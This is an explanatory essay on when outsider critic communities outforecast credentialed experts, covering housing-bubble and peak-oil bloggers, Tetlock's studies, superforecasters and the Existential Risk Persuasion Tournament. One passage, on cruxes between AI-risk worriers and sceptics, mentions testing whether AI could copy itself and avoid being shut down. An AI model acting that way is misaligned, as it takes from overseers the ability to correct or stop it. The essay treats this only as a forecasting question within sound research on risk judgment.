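# When outsider critic communities forecast risk better than credentialed experts

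## What is an outsider critic community, and what would it mean for one to beat the experts?

An outsider critic community is a group of people without official standing in a field who argue publicly that its recognised experts are wrong about a danger. Bloggers did this with American house prices before the 2008 crash. Amateur investigators do it with company accounts, and self-taught readers do it with scientific papers. The AI safety community, the people and organisations working to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, began in a similar position when its first members gathered online around 2000. Some of these groups saw a danger before the experts did, but many others warned of dangers that never materialised.

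Two blogs that began in 2005 provide one example of a successful forecast and one of a failed forecast. In *Housing Prices* (2005), Bill McBride of the blog Calculated Risk estimated that American homes were about 14% overvalued, and the housing bubble burst in 2007. Contributors to The Oil Drum debated "peak oil", the idea that world oil production would soon peak and then decline permanently. A contributor called "ace" put the peak in 2005, at an average of 73.72 million barrels a day, and in *World Oil Production Forecast* (2009), on the site Resilience, expected output to fall by about 2.2 million barrels a day each year. In 2025 the world produced 85.76 million barrels a day of crude oil and condensate (a light oil that comes up with natural gas), according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*.

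Both writers worked from official statistics, but ace's model was much more elaborate. It combined forecasts for over 80 countries and more than 300 large projects, while McBride used little more than house prices, incomes and mortgage rates. A reader at the time could not have told the good warning from the bad one by how much work went into each.

### Experts, dissenters and cranks

A credentialed expert is someone whose authority on a question rests on degrees, office or professional standing in the relevant field. A Nobel prize in physics, for example, does not make someone a credentialed expert on house prices. Ben Bernanke was a credentialed expert in July 2005, when he was the top economic adviser at the White House. He told a CNBC interviewer that month that he doubted house prices would fall nationally, and Calculated Risk (2005) reported the remark the same day.

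An insider dissenter is a credentialed person who breaks with the majority of the same field. Kenneth Deffeyes, a geologist and professor emeritus at Princeton, dated the world oil peak to Thanksgiving Day 2005, while the official agencies went on forecasting growth. Caltech, announcing his lecture *The Peak of World Oil Production* (2005), told the public to expect severe consequences for transport and farming. The economist Dean Baker is a happier example: The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counts him among the few people with a record of foreseeing major economic disasters. People often tell stories like Baker's as victories of outsiders over experts. They are quarrels inside a profession, and crediting them to outsiders makes outsiders look better than they were. (Charging Deffeyes's failure to the outsiders makes the same mistake in the other direction.)

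A crank is a persistent critic whose claims fail and who does not change them when they fail. Because this describes conduct over time, nobody can identify a crank from a first warning, however odd it sounds. Deffeyes (2006), in *Join us as we watch the crisis unfolding*, admitted an error of three weeks and moved his date for peak oil to 16 December 2005. One small correction, made within months, is little evidence of whether he was a crank. Repeating the December date ten years later, with output far above its 2005 level, would have been much stronger evidence that he was. Stuart Staniford, a former editor of The Oil Drum, did not behave like a crank. When the blog closed, he wrote in *What The Oil Drum Meant* (2013) that the world had clearly not passed peak oil, and that he was not sure anyone, himself included, had predicted the previous eight years perfectly.

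### Three ways of being outside

Some outsiders have no credentials, or none that readers can see. Ace used a pseudonym and offered charts and a list of earlier forecasts, so readers had to judge the work on its own.

Some outsider critics hold credentials in another field, often a neighbouring one. A co-founder of The Oil Drum wrote in *To Forbes* (2013) that he had spent many years in academia researching how to make holes in rock, starting with his doctorate in the late 1960s. He knew far more than most journalists about how oil comes out of the ground, but forecasting world output is a different subject, because output also depends on what companies and governments do when the price rises.

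Other outsider critics know the field but hold no position in it that would oblige anyone to listen. Doris Dungey, a mortgage professional, began by commenting on McBride's blog and later wrote for it under the name Tanta, according to a Los Angeles Times profile, *Blogger keeps finger on pulse of housing market* (2013). She explained in detail to the blog's readers how the mortgage market worked. Because she used a pseudonym, her professional standing could do little to persuade them.

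Each position has its own typical weakness. Someone from a neighboring field has real knowledge but may overestimate how far it applies. A reader replying to Staniford's farewell post recalled that commenters on The Oil Drum used to dismiss "above ground factors", such as bad mineral laws and weak government. Staniford's own explanation of why output had held up included one such factor, price. At $100 to $120 a barrel, it was worth extracting oil from poor sources such as the tight rocks of North Dakota and the tar sands of Canada. Someone like Dungey probably has the opposite problem, a close view of the trade but a narrower view of the whole economy.

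Most communities mix these types, and the mixture changes. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics wrote off AI safety as "very fringe". Yet the people arguing for it already included Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who founded a research centre on the subject at Berkeley in 2016. Russell is clearly an insider dissenter. A fair test of whether "the outsiders" were right has to be based on who belonged to the group when it made the forecast.

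### Four things a warning can get right or wrong

A warning usually contains separate claims about whether a danger exists, how it will come about, when it will strike, and how large it will be. One of these claims can turn out to be true even if the rest are false.

Oil is a good example, because the world did run short of it in 2026. Between March and September, global supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to International Energy Agency figures in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). The cause was the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Supply climbed back to 105.4 million barrels a day in October (on a broader measure than crude and condensate), and Reuters' *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) tied the recovery to Middle East exports. The oil was still in the ground,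 so someone who had warned in 2005 that depletion would soon cause a shortage was right that one would come, but wrong about the cause and about twenty years too early.

Such a person is not vindicated, because vindication means that later events showed a stated claim to be right. Even a vindicated person may be wrong about other claims. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that did not exist or did not come in the form and time stated, and ace's forecast was one, whatever happened in 2026. Staniford did better. He wrote in 2013 that at some point a large oil producer would probably descend into turmoil and prices would spike, but that there was no telling when. He had the mechanism right and gave no date. A warning like that is hard to refute, so issuing it carries little risk, but it still gives an importing country a reason to hold emergency stocks.

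The outsiders failed, but some experts were wrong too. Staniford recalls that Daniel Yergin, of the energy consultancy CERA, repeatedly predicted that production would resume its growth and prices would fall. By 2013 production had barely risen and oil cost over $100 a barrel. Staniford judges that the moderates on the blog came closest. The economist James Hamilton similarly concluded in Econbrowser's *The peak in world oil production is yet to come* that those who expected a peak in 2005 were wrong, as were some of their opponents.

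### Forecasting an event and detecting a wrong

Some warnings are about the future, and others are about something that already exists. An investigator who says a company's accounts are false is describing the present, and anyone who finds the forged invoices can confirm the claim, whereas no document can yet confirm an economist's prediction of a recession.

In 2005, McBride made both a forecast and a claim about a present condition. In March, he wrote on Calculated Risk (2005) that he expected a slowdown in real estate to lead the next recession, perhaps after high energy prices and rising interest rates had set it off. In the post's title, he questioned whether predicting recessions was a mug's game. In an April post, reprinted in *CR on Housing in 2005* (Calculated Risk, 2015), he defined a bubble as overvaluation plus speculation and argued that speculation was the thing to look for.

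Detecting a wrong takes access to evidence, patience, and some reason to look that the responsible expert lacks, and an outsider can have all of these. In forecasting, the decisive evidence does not exist yet for anybody, so the outsider has to judge probabilities better than the expert does. Success at one is therefore weak evidence of skill at the other. For example, a fraud hunter who has exposed five companies has not shown much ability to predict the next recession.

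House prices are an intermediate case. McBride's estimate of 14% overvaluation described the market at the time, but it depended on his stated assumption that prices in 1998 had been reasonable, which no document can settle. The later fall in prices supports his estimate but doesn't quite prove it, since prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to earlier overvaluation.

### Putting numbers on a forecast

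Comparing forecasters fairly takes three ideas from statistics. A base rate is how often something happens in a comparable group of cases. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur: of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely, about 80% happen. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all the forecasts:

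$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability stated for event $i$, $o_i$ is its outcome, and $N$ is the number of forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an outsider puts the chance of a housing crash in some country at 80%, and an official forecaster puts it at 20%. If the crash happens, the outsider's squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the official's is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it doesn't happen, the two errors swap. If both give the same forecasts for ten similar countries and two have a crash, the outsider's errors total 2 × 0.04 + 8 × 0.64 = 5.20, an average of 0.52. The official's total 2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04 = 1.60, an average of 0.16.

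| Forecast for every country | Score if a crash happens | Score if it does not | Average over ten countries, two crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The official is perfectly calibrated and the outsider is badly wrong overall, but journalists will call the outsider afterwards, who predicted both crashes. In the same table, an expert who denies every danger scores 0.20, far better than the alarmist outsider, but will be publicly wrong about both crashes.

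None of the three has any idea which countries are in trouble. Suppose a group does have some idea, and gives 60% to three countries, two of which crash, and 5% to the other seven. Its score is about 0.07, less than half the official's. Beating the experts would mean scoring better like this over many forecasts. A single forecast isn't enough to show it, because when an event has a true chance of 20%, someone who said 80% will, one time in five, get a better score by luck than someone who said 20%.

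Few real warnings come with a probability. Resilience's *It ain't over 'til the fat lady sings* gave an 80% probability that world oil production would peak at about 76.5 million barrels a day in 2011, give or take a year. Production went well past that level, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64. The article also described the broader hypothesis of a near or medium-term peak as confirmed "beyond any reasonable doubt", a claim that can't be scored because it has neither a number nor a date.

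### The comparison to ask for

Testing whether outsiders beat the experts requires comparing the two groups' forecasts on the same question at the same date, and counting the outsiders' misses as well as their hits.

Housing at the turn of 2005 comes close to meeting the first two conditions. In December 2004 the New York Fed's *Economic Policy Review* carried an article on whether home prices were the next bubble. It concluded that prices had essentially moved in line with family incomes and falling mortgage rates. A month later, McBride calculated that incomes and mortgage rates explained a rise of 34.5%, while prices had actually risen 49%. Had he published in 2007, the comparison would have been much less informative, because he would have had two more years of data than the Fed's economists.

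In Econbrowser's *The death of peak oil* (2013), Hamilton made this sort of comparison for oil by checking predictions that had received a lot of attention in 2005 against what had happened since. Choosing forecasts by the attention they drew at the time avoids selection by outcome, which means judging a kind of forecaster only from the cases that people remember because they came true.

Misses are the hardest part of a forecasting record to collect, and they include alarms that a good forecaster declined to raise. Calculated Risk (2025) lists several of these from McBride's later record, including his disagreement with the widely reported recession calls of 2011 and 2012, and his view in January 2018 that home prices were not inflated because lenders were behaving responsibly. A blogger who had predicted a bubble every year since 2005 would have been just as right about 2007. By January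 2026, Baker and Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the housing market in the mid-2000s, were drawing attention again for their doubts about the AI boom. It would help to know how many other crashes each has predicted.

Judging a community also requires deciding whose forecast counts. The Oil Drum, for example, published both ace and Staniford. Any forum with enough contributors will contain someone who turns out to be right, so the group's forecast has to be something like the typical view of its members, or of its most prominent ones, fixed before the outcome is known.

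Disputes about the AI safety community already depend on who is being judged and on which claims. The journalist Dylan Matthews concedes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he was wrong to dismiss the small circle who thought, around 2015, that AI would probably improve quickly and could matter enormously. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews the career of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed many of the first arguments about AI risk, and finds at each stage a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology. Both may well be right, since Matthews is judging a community on a broad claim and the forum post concerns one man's particular forecasts.

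## When are credentialed experts good forecasters, and when do they fail?

Outperforming experts is impressive only if the experts forecast well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years measuring how well experts forecast politics and economics, then entered a tournament that showed how much better talented amateurs could get.

### Tetlock's study of 284 experts

Tetlock began his study of expert forecasts in the mid-1980s and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. His 284 subjects all did some forecasting in their work, and they included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Many were wary of taking part, so he promised them anonymity.

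Each question offered three possible outcomes. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of a country's growth being below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. Published totals probably differ because some count each rating and others count each set of three. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reported more than 82,000 predictions, while Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, counted about 29,000, roughly a third as many.

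Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A forecaster can have one without the other. The imaginary official who gave every country a 20% chance of a housing crash was perfectly calibrated but did not discriminate at all.

He then compared the experts with simple benchmarks. One, the "dart-throwing chimp", gave each outcome a one-third chance. Another always predicted more of the same. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the average expert did slightly better than the chimp and slightly worse than the more-of-the-same rule. Formal statistical models did best. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*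 that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

Experts' forecasts were no more accurate when they had long experience or when the question was in their own specialty. The study did not test whether well-informed amateurs match the experts, though people often remember it as proof that they do. After publishing its review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the research consultancy Arb went back to the book and found that the "dilettantes" in the main comparison had PhDs and were answering questions outside their precise area. The only real amateurs were Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts.

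Good forecasters differed from bad ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock called the two groups foxes and hedgehogs, after a Greek saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied a single theory everywhere and often used words like "certain" and "impossible". Foxes drew on many sources, doubted grand theories and changed their minds more readily. Hedgehogs did much worse than chance, while foxes beat chance and sometimes beat a rule that predicted more of the same. When an outcome surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, and hedgehogs only 19%, according to Collins.

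Hedgehogs are much more accurate as a group than individually, because their extreme errors point in different directions and partly cancel out. The average of many hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of many foxes' forecasts. But when Tetlock asked foxes to break a question into many detailed scenarios, they found almost every scenario plausible, and their probabilities added up to 2.09 instead of 1.

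The finance professor John Cochrane defended the hedgehogs in the Cato Unbound exchange. He argued that economists mostly predict the effects of policies, such as a tariff or a minimum wage, and that a few firm principles help with that. His example was Milton Friedman, who in 1968 correctly reasoned from simple logic that continued inflation would bring stagnation without lowering unemployment. Cochrane also said that economists should not be able to forecast some events. If anyone knew that a bank run would happen tomorrow, depositors would start it today. So a missed crisis is weaker evidence of incompetence than it looks, although an expert can still be blamed for calling the crisis impossible.

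The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps guessing at random. Each question offered three reasonable outcomes, so the chimps scored well. If Tetlock had also asked whether an economy would grow by a million per cent, the experts would have done far better than the chimps. Caplan seems to be right, but the simple rule of predicting more of the same still beat the experts on the same questions.

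A post on Econlib (2005) predicted that crackpots would try to hijack Tetlock's findings, and something similar happened in British politics. Tetlock recalled that Michael Gove, who said that Britain had had enough of experts, brought up the book while campaigning to leave the European Union. But the study does not support trusting uninformed people over informed ones. At most, it shows that experts forecast little better than well-read non-experts.

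### Superforecasters and the intelligence analysts

Tetlock's experts had little reason to try hard, since nobody would learn their scores. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, gave forecasters a stronger incentive by running a tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

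The project recruited volunteers through alumni associations, science blogs and professional societies. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the project required a bachelor's degree and that almost two-thirds of the forecasters had some postgraduate training. They were amateurs in geopolitics, but they were not representative of the public.

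In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a 45-minute course in probability and some to teams, and both improved accuracy. For the second year, they put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, into five teams. These were the first superforecasters, people who are picked for top accuracy in scored forecasting tournaments and usually have no special knowledge of the subject.

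The 60 did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if they had simply been lucky. On questions open for at least a month, superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last, while untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 and 0.26. (The project used an older form of the score that runs from 0 to 2, which doubles the numbers for yes-or-no questions.) Some luck was still involved, since only about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019).

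According to Kokotajlo, most of the tournament's questions concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Many of the dangers that outsiders warn about are further off and less likely, so skill at answering IARPA's questions may not carry over to them.

The project became famous for a different claim. In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that its top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. This result appeals to anyone who doubts credentials, because amateurs had beaten professionals who had more information.

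Arb looked for the evidence and found an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein, IARPA's manager for the programme, and colleagues. It covered 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, but fewer than a fifth of them had closed when Ignatius wrote, so he may have seen other data. The Good Judgment Project's best method scored 34.7% better than the analysts, but the two groups combined their forecasts differently.

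The analysts had used a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as the group's probability. Such markets work poorly when few people trade. The Good Judgment method gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the average towards 0% or 100%. The second step helps because each person has only part of the evidence, so a simple average is too cautious. When the project's volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.

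The winning pool included thousands of regular forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. In *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, acknowledged that they had no data on whether any individual superforecaster had beaten any individual analyst. They added that a superforecaster-only market matched the weighted pool the following year, which suggests indirectly that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market too.

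In Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters* (2023), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run Arb, later put the like-for-like advantage at 10%, too small to be statistically significant. That comparison may not measure specialists against generalists, because, as a commenter on Arb's review pointed out, an analyst who knew the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble. The market also may not show the analysts at their best. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, questioned whether the market was more accurate than the analysts' ordinary written reports.

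The amateurs probably matched the professionals without access to classified information, though such information did sometimes help. US intelligence was calling the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable in early December 2021. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February 2022, and on 18 February they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv.

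The best forecasters may be experts who have practised forecasting. Leech and Yagudin describe a project with 217 questions on infectious disease in which experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts who were also experienced forecasters did best.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants forecast much larger dangers. The institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They answered short-run and long-run questions, exchanged arguments, and could earn money for persuading others as well as for being accurate.

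By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile.

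Both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The biggest errors were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY is a reading test with long passages.

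| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, the experts gave almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they still thought the outcome very unlikely. Both groups' forecasts would have misled anyone using them to plan for 2025.

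Forecasts of climate technology erred in the opposite direction, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This may partly explain why the two groups tied overall, but a handful of questions isn't enough to be sure.

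The tournament's most quoted forecasts can't be checked yet. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's 2023 summary, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. They disagreed most about AI. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse*, quoting The Economist, reports that AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the experts gave 12% and the superforecasters 2.1%.

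Shortly after these forecasts came out, some readers argued for trusting the superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) did so partly because the scant evidence on track records favoured generalists, and partly because people with low estimates of risk had better predicted what other participants would say. Two years later the first argument was much weaker, because the two groups had tied. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any long-term risk.

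The experts in this tournament were an unrepresentative sample of specialists. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which funds a good deal of work on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. More than half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. Some of the people the organisers counted as AI experts belonged to the AI safety community, whose members many academics still regarded as outsiders.

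Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on the format of the question. In a separate survey, the public's answers were about six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds (one in so many) instead of a percentage. Superforecasters are more used to such numbers, so the effect on them was probably smaller, but their 0.38% estimate may be more precise than anyone can justify.

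### Worried specialists and sceptical generalists

The tournament changed few minds, and the institute wanted to know why. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues selected 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. All the worried participants were domain experts, and most were recruited through effective altruists or staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and arguing on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

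At the start, the median worried participant saw a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and by the end that had fallen to 20%. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's small drop was partly due to outside events, since three of the six who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

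Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement. The two sides also have broadly similar expectations for the near future. The researchers looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's views. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

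The two sides differed mainly in their starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group looked at the record of intelligent species, and noted that the arrival of humans had often wiped out large mammals. The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, when the worried put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the typical worried participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical sceptic by 2450.

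The sceptics were also concerned about the danger, and one said that a 1% risk would be high. A government deciding whether to spend money on AI safety might find less disagreement here than the percentages suggest.

### When experience produces good judgment

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, explains why some experts develop reliable judgment and others only confidence. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgments were often excellent. They began as opponents but came to agree that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold.

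To forecast well, experts need an environment regular enough to contain stable clues about what will happen next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Klein's firefighters met both conditions, because fires follow physical laws and a commander who misreads one finds out within minutes. Picking shares doesn't meet the first condition, because any clue that works soon attracts so many buyers that it stops working.

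Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who correctly predicted which patients would get typhoid because he was infecting them himself, by examining their tongues without washing his hands. Each success made him more confident, but his confidence, like that of most experts, was a poor guide to whether he had learned anything.

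Weather forecasters benefit from stating a probability and finding out the next day whether it rained, and Gardner and Tetlock rank them among the best-calibrated professionals anyone has studied. Even they lose their advantage when forecasting more than about a week ahead. The political experts in Tetlock's study forecast events that came years later, if at all, and many explained away their failures as near misses or errors of timing. An economist may live through only one or two severe financial crises in a career, too few to learn their early signs.

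Human extinction is the extreme case, because no living expert has seen one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe it as an area with slow feedback on accuracy and few good stand-ins for the long-run outcome. Outsiders get no better feedback, so when the environment is irregular or feedback is slow, there is less reason to trust professionals' intuition and equally little reason to trust a blogger's.

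Kahneman and Klein also point out that one person can have skill in some parts of a job and none in others. A nurse may be excellent at noticing that an infant is getting sick but have no special insight into the hospital's budget three years from now. Someone deciding whether to trust an expert should therefore ask about the particular task, including whether anyone ever told the expert that an earlier answer was wrong.

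### How following the crowd protects a career

An expert can also know something and have good reasons not to say it. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled this in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). Their model is about managers deciding whether to invest, but it applies equally well to analysts forecasting a crash. The numbers below are made up to illustrate it.

Suppose the chance of a crash is 50%. Half of all analysts are able, but nobody knows which, including the analysts themselves. Each receives a private hint. An able analyst's hint is right 80% of the time, and a poor analyst's is right half the time. The crucial assumption is that able analysts all receive the same hint, because they are looking at the same real evidence, so if that evidence is misleading, they all receive the wrong hint. Poor analysts' hints are wrong at random.

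Ann speaks first and reports her hint honestly. Ben speaks next. Once everyone knows whether the crash came, employers work out how likely it is that Ben is able. If they believe he reported his own hint, the rules of probability give these results:

| | Ben was right | Ben was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ben agreed with Ann | 65% | 46% |
| Ben disagreed with Ann | 53% | 13% |

Being wrong hurts Ben's reputation far less if Ann was wrong too. In this model, two able analysts never disagree, so if Ben and Ann disagree, at least one of them must be a poor analyst, and the outcome suggests which. If both are wrong, they may both be able analysts misled by the evidence.

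Now suppose Ann has said there will be no crash and Ben's hint points to one. The two hints are equally reliable, so they cancel out and Ben is back to even odds of a crash. If he warns of a crash, he has an equal chance of ending up at 53% or at 13%, an average of about 33%. If he repeats Ann's forecast, he ends up at 65% or 46%, an average of about 56%, so he repeats it and keeps his own hint to himself.

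Employers also realise that Ben would agree with Ann whatever his hint was, so they learn nothing from his agreement and still think he has a 50% chance of being able. That is better than 33%, so Ben still has no reason to dissent. Charlie, who speaks third, hears two forecasts, but only Ann's contains any information, so he is in the same position as Ben and also agrees. A panel of thirty analysts might agree unanimously based on one person's evidence.

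Scharfstein and Stein drew on John Maynard Keynes, who wrote that it is better for reputation "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". This is not quite true with the numbers above, where being right alone (53%) beats being wrong in company (46%), but it becomes true when most analysts are able. If eight in ten are, the chance that Ben is able is 85% after he is wrong in company and 71% after he is right alone. So the pressure to conform may be strongest in the professions with the best reputations.

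Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in a 2000 comment on the paper that analysts can herd even without a shared hint. A more serious limit is that experts in the model gain only from a reputation for ability. An expert whose clients pay for independent views, or who has tenure and doesn't care what anyone thinks, may speak up. Anonymous bloggers have even less to lose, but they want readers, and in Tetlock's experience television producers prefer a confident story about a coming upheaval to a careful account of why things will probably stay the same. Outsiders may therefore be biased towards alarm, while professionals are biased towards agreement.

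### What analysts get paid for

Researchers can test these ideas on stock market analysts, who publish dated, numerical forecasts of company earnings and often change jobs. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than equally accurate experienced ones to lose their jobs after a bold forecast. Younger analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as the model predicts for people whose reputations are not yet established.

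In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Hong and Kubik studied promotions among about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. Accuracy helped an analyst move to a more prestigious firm, but among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move up. Accuracy mattered less and optimism more for analysts covering companies whose shares their own firm had helped to sell, and for analysts in general during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

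These are correlations, so employers might have valued something else that optimistic analysts also had, such as good relations with company managers, though that would give investors little reassurance.

Analysts are an unusually clear case, but other experts have milder versions of the same problem. Leech and Yagudin suggest that departments that fund science have an incentive to be optimistic about the projects they chose. The economist Robin Hanson argued in the Cato Unbound exchange that employers mostly reward academics for mastering difficult methods and pundits for being impressive and easy to classify, so neither group has much reason to care about accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock describe how Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate, warned his superiors in the Second World War that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. He was told that the commanding general knew this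 but needed them "for planning purposes".

### When a whole field can be wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) tries to explain when an outsider should expect a whole field to miss something. He begins with share prices. An ordinary person shouldn't expect to predict a large company's share price next month better than the market does, because anyone who could would be able to get rich by trading on it, and the trading would correct the price. For any other question, he advises asking whether someone who spotted an error would gain by fixing it.

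Often nobody would profit from correcting an expert's mistake. House prices can stay too high for years because people who think they are too high can refuse to buy but have no easy way to bet against a particular house. Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed had kept money too tight for years at an enormous cost to the country. Its governors would not have become richer by getting the policy right, and no outsider could earn a billion dollars by correcting them. After a new governor loosened policy in 2013, the economy did better. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view, but it is modest evidence because one country's recovery can have many causes.

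He describes other ways for a system to get stuck. Decision-makers may be unable to get information they need, even though someone has it. Patients, for instance, can't easily tell which hospital would give them the best chance of surviving, so hospitals have little reason to compete on survival rates. A system can also be broken in several places at once, so that no one can fix it alone even if everyone involved sees the problem. A young scientist who objects to a bad journal system still has to publish in it, because universities hire on the basis of those journals, and a university that ignored them would struggle to judge its applicants.

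Yudkowsky's claim for outsiders is more limited than it first appears. On Japan, he read economists who disagreed with the central bank and judged that they had the better argument, rather than working out monetary theory himself. In the terms used here, he sided with insider dissenters. A reader who can follow an argument between specialists may be able to judge which side is stronger without being able to produce the argument.

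But people who are wrong can use the same reasoning. A peak-oil blogger in 2005 could have argued, perhaps correctly, that official agencies had every reason to reassure the public and that no forecaster there would be rewarded for announcing a crisis. World oil output still kept growing. Bad incentives make experts more likely to be wrong, but they don't show which direction the truth lies in or whether a particular critic has found it.

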